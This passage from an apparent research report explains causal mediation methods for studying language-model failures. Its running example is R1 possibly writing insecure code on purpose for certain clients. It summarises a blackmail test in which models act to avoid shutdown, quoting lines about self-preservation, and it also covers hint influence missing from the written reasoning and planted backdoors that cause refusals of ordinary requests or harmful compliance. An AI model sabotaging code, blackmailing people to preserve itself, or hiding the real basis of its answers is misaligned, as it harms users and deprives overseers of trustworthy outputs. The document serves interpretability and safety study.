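In the first equation, β₁ is the total effect. In the second, β₂ is the trigger's effect on the remark. The third divides responsibility for the outcome between the trigger and the remark. Each ε is an error term that stands for all other influences. A hidden variable that affects both the remark and the code enters both ε₂ and ε₃, which makes them correlated. Ordinary mediation analysis assumes that this correlation, ρ, is zero. Imai and colleagues instead treat it as unknown:

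1. Fit the first two equations. This is safe, because the experimenter randomised the trigger.
2. From the errors of these two equations, calculate their standard deviations, σ₁ and σ₂, and the correlation between them, ρ̃.
3. Pick a value for ρ and calculate the indirect effect it implies: δ = (β₂σ₁/σ₂) × [ρ̃ − ρ√((1 − ρ̃²)/(1 − ρ²))].
4. Repeat the third step for other values of ρ.

If the trigger affects the remark at all, the indirect effect is zero only when ρ equals ρ̃. At that value, the hidden variable accounts for all of the association between remark and code that remains after adjusting for the trigger.

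With equal numbers of triggered and untriggered runs, the worked example has β₂ = 0.5, σ₁ = 0.419, σ₂ = 0.406 and ρ̃ = 0.111. The direct effect in the last column is the total effect of 8.2 points minus the indirect effect.

| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect (points) | Direct effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 10.9 | −2.7 |
| 0 | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 7.6 |
| 0.111 | 0 | 8.2 |
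| 0.20 | −4.7 | 12.9 |

At ρ = 0 the indirect effect is 5.7 points, between the pure and total versions calculated earlier (5.0 and 6.0), because these equations leave out the interaction between trigger and remark. The effect falls to zero at ρ = 0.111. The square of ρ is the share of the leftover variation in the remark that the hidden variable explains, multiplied by the corresponding share for the code. A hidden variable that explained 11% of each would therefore be enough to reduce the indirect effect to zero.

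If a hidden variable makes both the remark and insecure code more likely, as difficulty might, ρ is positive and the ordinary analysis overstates the indirect effect. If the variable makes the remark more likely but insecure code less likely, ρ is negative and the ordinary analysis understates the effect.

Published studies give some idea of what counts as a low threshold. Imai and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 136 students each watched a news report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. The public-order version seemed to make students less tolerant of the Klan by making them care more about order, and this indirect effect would disappear only at a correlation of −0.68. In *Assessing the Mediating Role of Internal Migration in Bushfire‐Related Changes*, Lin, Bailie and colleagues (2026) studied whether bushfires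 in Australia alter the local supply of doctors by causing people to move. Their estimated indirect effects reached zero at a correlation of about 0.10. They advised caution, although the estimates were not statistically significant even before allowing for confounding.

By this standard, the coding example is as fragile as the bushfire result, but this is partly because each program counts only as secure or insecure. Even a powerful cause explains little of the variation in a yes-or-no outcome. The difficulty described above, which doubles both rates, produces a ρ of only about 0.06, yet that would cut the indirect effect from 5.7 points to 2.7. Comparing the threshold with the correlation that a known confounder produces is therefore more informative than comparing it with thresholds from studies that measured attitudes on a scale. Imai and colleagues also point to a version of the method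 for yes-or-no variables, which would suit the coding data better than linear models.

Their analysis covers only confounders that precede the trigger. If the trigger itself shortens R1's reasoning, that side effect breaks the fourth assumption, and their analysis doesn't help. VanderWeele and a co-author offer a separate sensitivity analysis for such cases.

Another option is to estimate a different effect. *The Mediating Role of Systemic Inflammation and Moderating Role of Race/Ethnicity* used "randomized analogue" effects to deal with a gene variant that was more common among Black participants and was associated with both inflammation (the mediator) and dementia. For R1, this would mean giving each triggered run a mediator value drawn at random from similar untriggered runs, instead of the value that the same run would have had without the trigger. An analyst who has recorded the length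 of reasoning can estimate such an effect, but it doesn't describe what would have happened in any individual run.

### The E-value

The E-value doesn't require linear equations or a choice of ρ. Its logic goes back to a 1959 argument about smoking, which Xiang, Zhang and Feng recount in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026). Cornfield and colleagues argued that if smokers had nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, a hidden factor could explain all of the difference only if its association with smoking was at least as strong, but nobody had found such a factor.

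VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, turned this kind of argument into a single number. Suppose that a hidden variable multiplies the risk of the outcome by at most a, and is at most b times as common in one exposure group as in the other. It can then inflate the observed risk ratio by a factor of at most

B = ab/(a + b − 1)

The E-value is the strength at which a hidden variable with two equal associations could just explain away the whole result. Setting a and b both equal to E, and B equal to the observed risk ratio RR, gives E²/(2E − 1) = RR. The solution is

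E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a mediated effect, RR is the risk ratio that corresponds to the total natural indirect effect. In the worked example, this compares the 27.2% rate of insecure code in triggered runs with the 21.2% rate that would result if the remark were only as common as it is without the trigger. The ratio is 0.272/0.212 = 1.28, and so

E = 1.28 + √(1.28 × 0.28) ≈ 1.89

Researchers usually take such a number to mean that a hidden variable could completely explain away the indirect effect only if it had risk ratios of at least 1.89 with both the remark and insecure code, beyond any variables already adjusted for. If one risk ratio were only 1.5, the other would have to be about 3. Strictly, the bound depends on the hidden variable's association with the outcome and on its imbalance between triggered and untriggered runs with the same mediator value, like the 25% and 48% above.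 The association with the mediator is a more intuitive substitute for that imbalance.

An E-value of 1.89 means that weaker confounding can't explain the whole effect, but a confounder above that threshold may not be enough to explain it either. For example, difficulty that doubles both rates exceeds 1.89 on both counts. The formula allows it to create a ratio of up to 1.33, but with half the tasks hard, it creates a ratio of only 1.16. A confounder below the threshold could still explain much of the effect. The E-value doesn't show whether such a confounder exists, and it doesn't account for a keyword search that misses half the remarks.

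The E-value also doesn't account for chance, so VanderWeele and Ding recommend calculating a second one for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. With 250 independent runs per condition, the 95% interval for the mediated ratio would be about 0.99 to 1.66. Because this includes 1, the second E-value would be 1, the lowest possible. With 1,000 runs per condition, the lower limit would be 1.13 and its E-value about 1.5.

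Researchers have not agreed on how high an E-value must be to be reassuring. O’Dean, Sunderland and colleagues (2023), in *Potential Mediators of a School-Based Digital Intervention Targeting Six Lifestyle Risk Behaviours*, examined whether a health programme in Australian schools worked by changing students' knowledge, intentions, self-control and confidence. Apart from one direct effect with an E-value just under 2, their significant direct and indirect effects had E-values between 1.29 and 1.57. They warned that fairly weak confounding could explain these results. *The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities*, a study of older workers in Germany, described its mediational E-values as relatively high, including 1.92 for its comparison of women. VanderWeele and Ding, who introduced the E-value, saw a value of 1.8, with 1.4 for the confidence limit, as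 comparatively weak evidence that breastfeeding protects against childhood leukaemia.

The figure of 1.89 is therefore better than most of those from the Australian schools, but it would not be strong evidence about R1. Some programming tasks go wrong much more easily than others, so a twofold difference in failure rates between groups of tasks would not be unusual. The same figure would be more convincing if the analyst had compared only runs of the same task, because a hidden variable would then have to double both rates among runs of a single prompt.

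### Setting the mediator by editing or resampling

Researchers can stop R1 partway through its reasoning, change the text, and let it continue, which is better than only calculating how bad the confounding might be. The obvious edits are to delete the remark about a sensitive client or to add a sentence saying that the client is an ordinary customer.

Handwritten sentences can be misleading, however. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage models from blackmail by inserting sentences that, for example, expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences that were handwritten, or taken from other models or from another run of the same model, had little effect on the final decision on average. The researchers also had the model generate many possible next sentences and selected those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail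 entirely. Models often ignored or quickly overrode text that did not fit their reasoning. So R1's remark might still matter even if deleting it by hand left the code unchanged.

Resampling can also solve the confounding problem. A researcher could take R1's reasoning for a Tibetan client, cut it off just before the remark, and generate several hundred continuations from that point, some of which would contain the remark. All would share the same prompt and earlier reasoning, so neither the difficulty of the task nor anything R1 wrote before the cut could explain a difference in the code. Only the random sampling of words would determine which continuations contained the remark. Repeating this across many tasks would give the remark's average effect. If the remark raised the rate of insecure code by 12 percentage points, and the trigger made the remark 50 points more common, the indirect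 effect would be about 6 points, provided the remark does as much harm in runs where the trigger causes it as in other runs.

Two difficulties remain. Sentences that describe the client as sensitive may differ from the alternatives in other ways, such as delaying the technical planning. The same idea may also reappear in R1's reasoning a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues resampled again whenever the deleted idea returned, and compared outcomes only for continuations that never contained it. This keeps the idea out, but it brings back a little of the original problem. Shorter continuations have fewer chances to repeat an idea, so selecting those without it may also select for brevity.

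Their main application was a test in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. They used four reasoning models, including a later version of R1. For each, they collected 20 chains of reasoning that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations from every sentence. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove, usually disappearing after one to four attempts. Removing them hardly changed what the models did. The distribution of outcomes shifted by an average of 0.001 to 0.003 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, where zero means no change. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, 0.003 is a shift of about four percentage points. Sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect on the outcome.

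This suggests that the stated wish to survive was mostly a rationalisation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating AI misbehaviour, lists the finding among cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have a benign explanation. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Macar and colleagues removed sentences about self-preservation but left the threat of shutdown in the prompt, where it could still influence each later step. They described their result as a null finding and warned that a model's internal states may not match its text. A model that blackmails someone because it has noticed some leverage and made a plan is also hardly benign, even if it has no interest in its own survival.

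### Influence that the reasoning does not mention

A search for the word "sensitive" might also miss much of the effect that passes through the reasoning. Macar and colleagues took a smaller model trained on R1's answers and gave it multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. They chose 40 questions on which the hint was effective and, for each, a chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted the first part of that reasoning after the same question without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times. The more of the reasoning they pasted, the more often the model chose the hinted answer.

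In potential-outcomes notation, this measures Y(0, M(1)), with the whole text as the mediator. The influence usually built up gradually rather than entering at one sentence. For example, models that had seen a hint wrote "Wait", a common sign of second thoughts, 30% less often. A Tibetan client might affect R1's reasoning in the same way, with slightly fewer checks at each stage and no comment on the client. An analysis that treated only explicit remarks as the mediator would wrongly count this influence as a direct effect.

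Transplanting whole chains of reasoning would capture it, but R1's reasoning often repeats the client's name, so pasting that reasoning after a neutral prompt would introduce the trigger along with the mediator. Researchers would have to use reasoning that never names the client, just as Macar and colleagues used reasoning that never mentioned the hint. Reasoning that omits the name may not be typical of R1.

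### Plans followed by refusals

R1's refusals involving Falun Gong raise the possibility that its written reasoning is not the mediator at all. R1 often wrote detailed plans before refusing, and these sometimes included code. In some cases it wrote that the group was sensitive and that it would concentrate on the technical side, then refused anyway. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch" because no external filter could have caused the refusals.

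Anyone who read only the plan would have expected a program, so the trigger seems to cause refusals by a route that bypasses the plan's conclusion. Researchers could test this by taking R1's reasoning about the same task for a neutral client, placing it after the request for Falun Gong, and seeing how often R1 still refuses. This would measure Y(1, M(0)), the mixed outcome on which the natural direct effect depends. If the refusal rate stayed near the original 45%, the written reasoning would have little to do with the refusals. A sharp fall would mean that something in the original reasoning mattered, perhaps just the repetition of the name. However, the borrowed reasoning might not fit the request, and text that seems out of place tends to have less influence on a model's output, so the test could exaggerate the direct effect.

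Even a clear result for refusals would not settle the question for insecure code. A model can start a refusal in a single step, without written reasoning. Macar and colleagues point out that text and internal computation are more likely to agree when a problem is too complex to solve in one step. Writing a secure program is more like such a problem, so the plan could affect the code substantially even if it has no effect on refusals.

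Comparing each plan with the finished program would show where the flaws enter. When CrowdStrike repeatedly asked R1 to build a website for Uyghurs, 35% of the results stored passwords with insecure protection or none. If the plans for those websites also left out proper protection, the flaw was already present in the written reasoning, whatever had shaped it. If the plans included the protection but the code omitted it, the cause must have acted later, and an internal state of the network would be a better candidate for the mediator. The second pattern would also show that R1 had considered the safer design. Value-driven sabotage requires this, but a model can also depart from its plan by mistake. CrowdStrike has not published this comparison.

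## Gender bias in GPT-2: natural effects measured inside a network

Internal states are harder to read than written plans, but researchers can control them more precisely. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues studied gender bias, such as a tendency to assume that a nurse is a woman, by copying internal states between runs of a language model. They mainly used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. R1 is more than 400 times larger than the largest GPT-2.

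*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of language models, credits the study with popularising methods that much of the field now builds on.

### Four runs of the same network

Given the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" as the next word and 22.4% to "she". Vig and colleagues defined the outcome as the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it, here 3.1/22.4 ≈ 0.14. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 31.5/2.4 ≈ 13.1. They expressed effects as proportional changes, so the total effect for this prompt is 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 93. For occupations with a male stereotype, they substituted "woman" and used the ratio of "she" to "he".

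GPT-2 processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer represents every word as a list of numbers. In this study, a "neuron" is one position in that list, and the mediator is the neuron's value at the occupation word. Measuring its natural effects takes four runs:

| Run | Prompt | Value of the neuron | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The nurse said that | Its own, which the researcher stores | Y(0, M(0)) |
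| 2 | The man said that | Its own, which the researcher stores | Y(1, M(1)) |
| 3 | The nurse said that | Copied from run 2 | Y(0, M(1)) |
| 4 | The man said that | Copied from run 1 | Y(1, M(0)) |

In runs 3 and 4, the network computes normally until it reaches the neuron. The researcher then overwrites the neuron's value, and the later layers use the new one. Compared with run 1, run 2 gives the total effect, run 3 the pure natural indirect effect, and run 4 the natural direct effect.

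The pure indirect effect and the direct effect need not add up to the total effect, so Ban and colleagues used the total indirect effect, which compares run 2 with run 4, and measured every effect as a log odds ratio.

The total effect measures more than stereotyping. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a ratio of 1 for "nurse", but it should still prefer "he" after "man". If its ratio for "man" were also 13.1, its total effect would be 12.1. A neuron that carries the effect might therefore represent gender in general. Some evidence suggests that stereotypes matter too. The effects tended to be larger for occupations that people rated as more strongly gendered, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.45 using the logarithm of the effect.

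### Where the effects lay

Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 occupations to make 2,873 prompts. In GPT-2 small, copying the values of 4% of the neurons changed the outcome as much as copying all of them. Of these neurons, 57% were in the word embeddings (the numbers the network initially uses to represent each word) or the first hidden layer.

They also studied attention heads, the components that determine how much the network draws on each earlier word when processing the current one. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The main prompts came from Winobias, a collection of sentences with two occupations and an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, while "was screaming" suggests the farmer. The intervention changed "she" to "he", and the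 mediator was the attention that a head paid from the pronoun to the earlier words.

Ten heads were enough to match the effect of all 144, and the first six the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Of the three heads with the largest individual effects, one attended to the occupation that fitted the stereotype, another to the words just after it, and the third to the other occupation. Many of the remaining 134 heads reduced the effect, so copying all 144 combined contributions that partly cancelled out, whereas the search looked for heads that increased the effect.

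The total effects varied with the size of the model:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Occupation prompts | Winobias, selected examples | Winobias, all usable examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distil | 82 | 130.9 | 0.118 | 0.012 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 | 112.3 | 0.249 | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 | 116.0 | 0.774 | 0.474 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 | 96.9 | 0.751 | 0.427 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 | 225.2 | 1.049 | 0.660 |

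For the "selected" column, Vig and colleagues removed examples with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive effect. This left 87 of 160 examples for GPT-2 small. Selecting examples by their effect inflates the average, but the effect also grows with model size when all examples are included. On the occupation prompts, the effect shows no steady trend with model size, although the largest model has by far the largest effect.

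These numbers depend heavily on the use of ratios. On the selected Winobias examples, the effect in GPT-2 XL is about nine times that in the distilled model, but less than five times if measured as a difference between normalised probabilities. Ratios can also make neurons seem to amplify one another. In GPT-2 small, copying all the neurons multiplied the outcome by an average of 113, while the individual neurons' effects added up to only 4.0. Vig and colleagues interpreted this as synergy, but many small, independent increases would also multiply to 113 if they added up to only about 4.7, its natural logarithm.

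The location of the effects is less certain than their existence. When Vig and colleagues replaced occupations with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the effects in GPT-2 medium were spread much more evenly across the layers. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Chintam and colleagues masked heads instead and found GPT-2's gender-bias heads mostly in the last four layers. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) reports that two ways of ranking heads in the newer Llama-7B gave different results for where the bias was.

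How concentrated the effect is also differs between models. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched for the sets of heads with the largest joint effect on Winobias. In GPT-2 small, the best 10% of heads they found had 92% of the effect of the best 40%. The figure was 93% for Qwen3-1.7B but only 27% for Llama-3.2-1B. An investigator therefore can't assume that a few components will explain a failure in another model.

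### Why a network is easier to study than a patient

Unlike a patient, a network can be run under both conditions from the same starting point, and a researcher can store every number it computes. Run 4 produces the mixed outcome directly, so the researcher can calculate the natural effects for each prompt with simple arithmetic, without the four assumptions about confounding.

Task difficulty, for example, could create a false indirect effect in an analysis of R1's written remarks. It can't here, because all four runs use the same task and the researcher sets the mediator. In the earlier variation on the worked example, a hidden 10% of runs distorted the direct effect. That can't happen here either, because the researcher would observe the mixed outcome in those runs too.

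The two prompts can still differ in more than the intended property. "Man" differs from "nurse" in gender, but it is also not an occupation and is a much more common word. A neuron that responds to either of these other differences could have an indirect effect if it also influences the pronoun. Similarly, replacing a Tibetan client with an American one changes the politics, the place and probably the typical quality of associated code. Computing the indirect effect exactly does not show which of these differences the mediator carries.

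Random sampling becomes a problem again when outputs are long. Vig and colleagues read the probabilities of a pronoun or a short continuation directly from the network, so they didn't need to sample text. A coding model usually picks each word of a program at random according to its probabilities, and each choice influences the next. After two runs diverge, a state from the middle of one program may have no counterpart in the other. Researchers can avoid this by copying only states that precede the first word of the answer and averaging the results over many samples, but they will then miss mediators that arise while the model is writing.

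Copying can also create states that the network never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two neurons whose joint values always lie within a circle. If the radius is 1, the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible, but combining the first value of one with the second value of the other can give (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The same can happen with almost any other shape. These new states do no harm if the differences don't affect later layers, but they may also activate a pathway that is normally inactive, and the experiment would then reveal a mechanism that the model doesn't use.

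Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for this problem in several models, using tasks that included a choice between "he" and "she". In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. This is reassuring for the GPT-2 results, but the test can miss unusual combinations of neuron values that are individually normal. When Liu and Chen planted pathways in GPT-2 that produced such combinations, the test detected them on the pronoun task little better than chance.

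### Choosing the mediator

Mueller and colleagues give an example close to the question of sabotage. If a model refuses a request, the mediator could be a concept of toxicity or a superficial feature that often accompanies toxic requests, such as the mention of a demographic group. To distinguish these, a researcher needs a mediator that captures only one of them.

A whole layer is too coarse for this because all information passes through it. Copying the layer has the same effect as changing the prompt, so the layer "mediates" 100% of any effect. Single neurons are much finer, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. If a neuron responded to Tibet, mountains and old code, we couldn't tell from its indirect effect which of them made the program insecure.

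Many researchers therefore use directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. They can look for a direction that represents a concept they have named in advance, or they can train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs the model's internal states from a small number of active features. The survey's advice depends on the goal:

| Mediator | Main weakness | Suitable use |
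|---|---|---|
| Complete layers | Combine too many kinds of information | Narrowing a search, or editing a model |
| Neurons and attention heads | Often have several unrelated roles | Locating a behaviour |
| Directions or subspaces for a chosen concept | Training may create the concept instead of finding it | Testing a specific hypothesis |
| Features learned by an autoencoder | Reconstruct the model's states imperfectly and need labels | Explaining a behaviour without a prior hypothesis |

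"The model represents this client as an adversary" is a specific hypothesis, so the third row is the natural choice. It requires pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the client is an adversary, and these are hard to write. Even a successful search for that representation would not be conclusive, because it may find a way to control the answer that the model does not normally use. In four language models, Liu and Chen planted pathways that were inactive on all the test prompts, then trained a standard method for finding the direction that represents gender. For pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of the method's successes on the pronoun task came mainly through the planted pathways.

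Neurons may deserve more attention than Mueller and colleagues give them in their survey. They advise that neurons and heads are often not the best place to start, partly because autoencoder features had explained behaviour with fewer components. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed that neurons can explain behaviour with similarly few components, using a better method of estimating each neuron's importance and a different choice of neurons. They used values from inside each layer's feed-forward block, whereas Vig and colleagues had used the layer's representation of the word. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 of these neurons almost completely explained the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. Hostility towards a client is less clear-cut than grammatical number, so it may be harder to isolate.

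The choice also depends on compute. An exact search needs at least one extra run for every component and prompt, which quickly becomes impractical in a model as large as R1. Researchers can instead estimate all the indirect effects at once using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each component. These estimates can be wrong when a large change has a different effect from a small one, so it makes sense to check the most important components by copying their actual values.

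### The origin of the bias

Vig and colleagues measured the total effect on the occupation prompts in a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights. It was 0.12, compared with 112.3 in the trained model. The bias therefore comes from training and not from the network's design alone.

That leaves open what in training was responsible. GPT-2 learned to predict the next word of its training text. If in that text "she" follows "nurse" more often than "he" does, a model that predicts accurately will reproduce the imbalance. The imbalance would then come from the data, but the training objective would reward the model for learning it. Vig and colleagues suggested that larger models show more bias because they imitate their training text more closely, but comparing models of different sizes doesn't test what would happen with different text or a different objective.

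More detailed measurements inside GPT-2 would not show whether the bias comes from the training data or the training objective. To test the data, researchers could swap the genders in half of the sentences about occupations and retrain with the same objective. To test the objective, they could retrain on the original text with an added penalty for unequal pronoun probabilities. Repeating the four runs in each new model would show whether the change in training had weakened the original pathway or the network had learned to offset it elsewhere.

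## The GPT-2 circuit for indirect objects: activation patching and its blind spots

Activation patching, now a standard tool, copies internal states from one run of a model into another, as Vig and colleagues did to study gender bias. Researchers know its strengths and faults best from one small task, completing a sentence with its indirect object. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small does so about 80% of the time, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

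*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the network's 144 attention heads and sorted them into seven groups. Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads in the earlier layers detect that "John" has appeared twice. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") use this information to steer later heads away from "John". Name movers then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. Negative name movers push towards the wrong name, and backup name movers matter more when the name movers are disabled.

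### How researchers use patching

A patching experiment needs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and an altered prompt, on which it doesn't. For this task, the altered prompt often contains three different names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". For a conditional failure, the clean prompt would contain the trigger and the altered prompt would omit it.

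The outcome Y is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the network's raw score for a word, and each extra point of difference multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 2.7. Let X be 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the altered one. Researchers can copy in either direction:

- **Denoising** runs the altered prompt and copies in one component's state from the clean run. The gain is Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), the pure natural indirect effect.
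- **Noising** runs the clean prompt and copies in one component's state from the altered run. The loss is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), the total natural indirect effect.

Researchers often score a component by dividing the effect of patching it by the total effect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a score near 1 as a sign that the component is a sufficient mediator. Researchers score every component, rank them, and treat the highest-ranked ones as the circuit. Noising is currently more common than denoising.

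### The interaction between two components

The two directions can give very different rankings. To see why, suppose that components A and B both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the altered one, and that the outcome is

Y = aA + bB + cAB

Here a and b are the components' own effects, and c is their interaction. Denoising A changes it from 0 to 1 while B stays at 0, so the gain is a. Noising A changes it from 1 to 0 while B stays at 1, so the loss is (a + b + c) − b = a + c. The loss from noising both components is a + b + c, but their separate losses add up to a + b + 2c, which counts the interaction twice.

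| | a, b, c | Gain from restoring A alone | Loss from removing A alone | Loss from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The components' effects add up | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Either component is enough | 1, 1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The behaviour needs both | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, removing them one at a time shows no effect, even though together they account for all of it. If the behaviour needs both, removing either one eliminates it, so each appears responsible for all of it.

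Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved a general version of this result for transformers, the type of network to which GPT-2 belongs. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total, the residual stream, which also carries earlier results past the layer. Every component therefore has a bypass, and this bypass plays the part of B. Noising measures

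total natural indirect effect = pure natural indirect effect + interaction

where the interaction is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0, M(0)). Patching several components together adds a further term for every pair, trio and larger subset of them. For a circuit of 26 heads, that makes about 67 million possible terms.

### When the interaction is small

The size of the interaction depends on three things: how far the change of prompt moves the component's output (δ_M), how far it moves the bypass (δ_B), and how sharply the rest of the network's response curves between the four runs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derived the formula

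interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives, a measure of curvature. The interaction can be no larger than the product of the two distances and the greatest curvature. It is zero if the later layers are affine over this range, meaning that they compute a constant plus a weighted sum of their inputs.

Suppose the residual stream is a single number z that starts at 0, and the later layers compute z + z². If the component and the bypass each add 1 to z, the pure effect is 2 and the total effect through the component is 4, so interaction makes up half of what noising measures. If each adds only 0.1, the two effects are 0.11 and 0.13, and interaction makes up 15%.

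In six heads of the indirect-object circuit, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance between the clean state and the state copied in. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ranked all the heads of several models by both methods. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation (1 means the same order) was 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On the indirect-object task, it was 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used new names with no repetition. With new names, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was only 0.15.

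This explains why Vig and colleagues found little interaction among attention heads when they changed a single pronoun. It also means some tests of patching are too easy. Researchers often check their methods on small transformers that are compiled from computer programs and have known correct circuits. In 99 of 129 such transformers, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction.

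Choosing very similar prompts reduces the interaction but can hide part of the mechanism. When the names are simply swapped, both prompts still contain a repeated name, and all four induction heads drop out of the noising method's top 26. With three new names instead, one of these heads ranks second. Comparing a Tibetan client with a Uyghur client might likewise give clean results for R1 but hide the effects of whatever the two names have in common.

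### Heads that patching hides or inflates

The following averages come from 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three new names in each altered prompt. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Total natural indirect effect | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
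| L9H0 | Backup name mover | +0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 | 63 | 5 |

Restoring L9H9 in the altered run multiplies the odds of the right name by 13, more than restoring any other head does. Removing it from the clean run divides those odds by only 1.3. Removing L9H6, another head that copies the right name, improves the answer. Restoring L8H6 alone does not help, but removing it from the clean run does more damage than removing any other head.

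Neither ranking is the correct one. Noising underrates the name movers and the four backup heads that most resemble them. Denoising leaves eight of the nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads outside the top 26, because their information is useful only if later heads use it. The effects also vary a lot across prompts, which neither ranking shows. For 22 of the 26 heads, the pure effect's standard deviation is larger than its average.

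A negative interaction might suggest that a backup head duplicates the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by disabling the three name movers and measuring the backup heads again. Three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers had almost the same effect as before. The effect of L10H2, whose interaction had been close to zero, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2 went from harming the answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). Patching one head at a time can therefore reveal that a head interacts with the rest of the network, but not which components it interacts with.

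Interactions between heads also make it hard to say how much of a behaviour a circuit explains. Disabling the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but disabling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Disabling the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already disabled.

Suppose R1 has two separate routes from a Tibetan client to insecure code, and either is enough to produce it. Noising one route at a time would show no effect for either. Denoising would detect both, but would miss a component that works only in combination with another. Running both methods takes little compute, and a large difference between their results is a reason to test groups of components. Testing every group is impossible, since even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads. Wang and colleagues found the backup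 heads only because they had a hypothesis about which heads to disable together.

### Backdoors: patching a failure of known origin

These problems concern the mechanism. Studying a failure whose origin is already known helps show what patching can reveal about origins. A backdoor is a conditional failure that an attacker plants in a model, typically by training it on examples that pair a trigger with the bad behaviour. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted three kinds of backdoor in versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. One made the model mislabel news stories, another made it refuse ordinary requests, and the third made it comply with harmful ones.

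They first averaged each head's output over prompts with the trigger. They then inserted this average into runs without the trigger and measured how much more likely the planted response became, which is a form of denoising. Finally, they set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero in triggered runs and counted how often the backdoor still worked:

| Model | Planted behaviour | No heads removed | 8 removed | 16 removed | 32 removed |
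|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Mislabelling | 100% | 95% | 29% | 10% |
| Llama | Refusal | 100% | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Llama | Harmful compliance | 76% | 12% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen | Mislabelling | 92% | 85% | 60% | 31% |
| Qwen | Refusal | 100% | 88% | 82% | 91% |
| Qwen | Harmful compliance | 79% | 77% | 67% | 54% |

Yu and colleagues wrote in their abstract that removing about 3% of the heads reduces the success rate by over 90%, but this is true of only two of the six backdoors. Llama's mislabelling backdoor seems to involve redundancy, because removing the eight highest-ranked heads lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points, while removing eight more lowered it by another 66. But a success rate can also fall suddenly when a gradual decline crosses a threshold.

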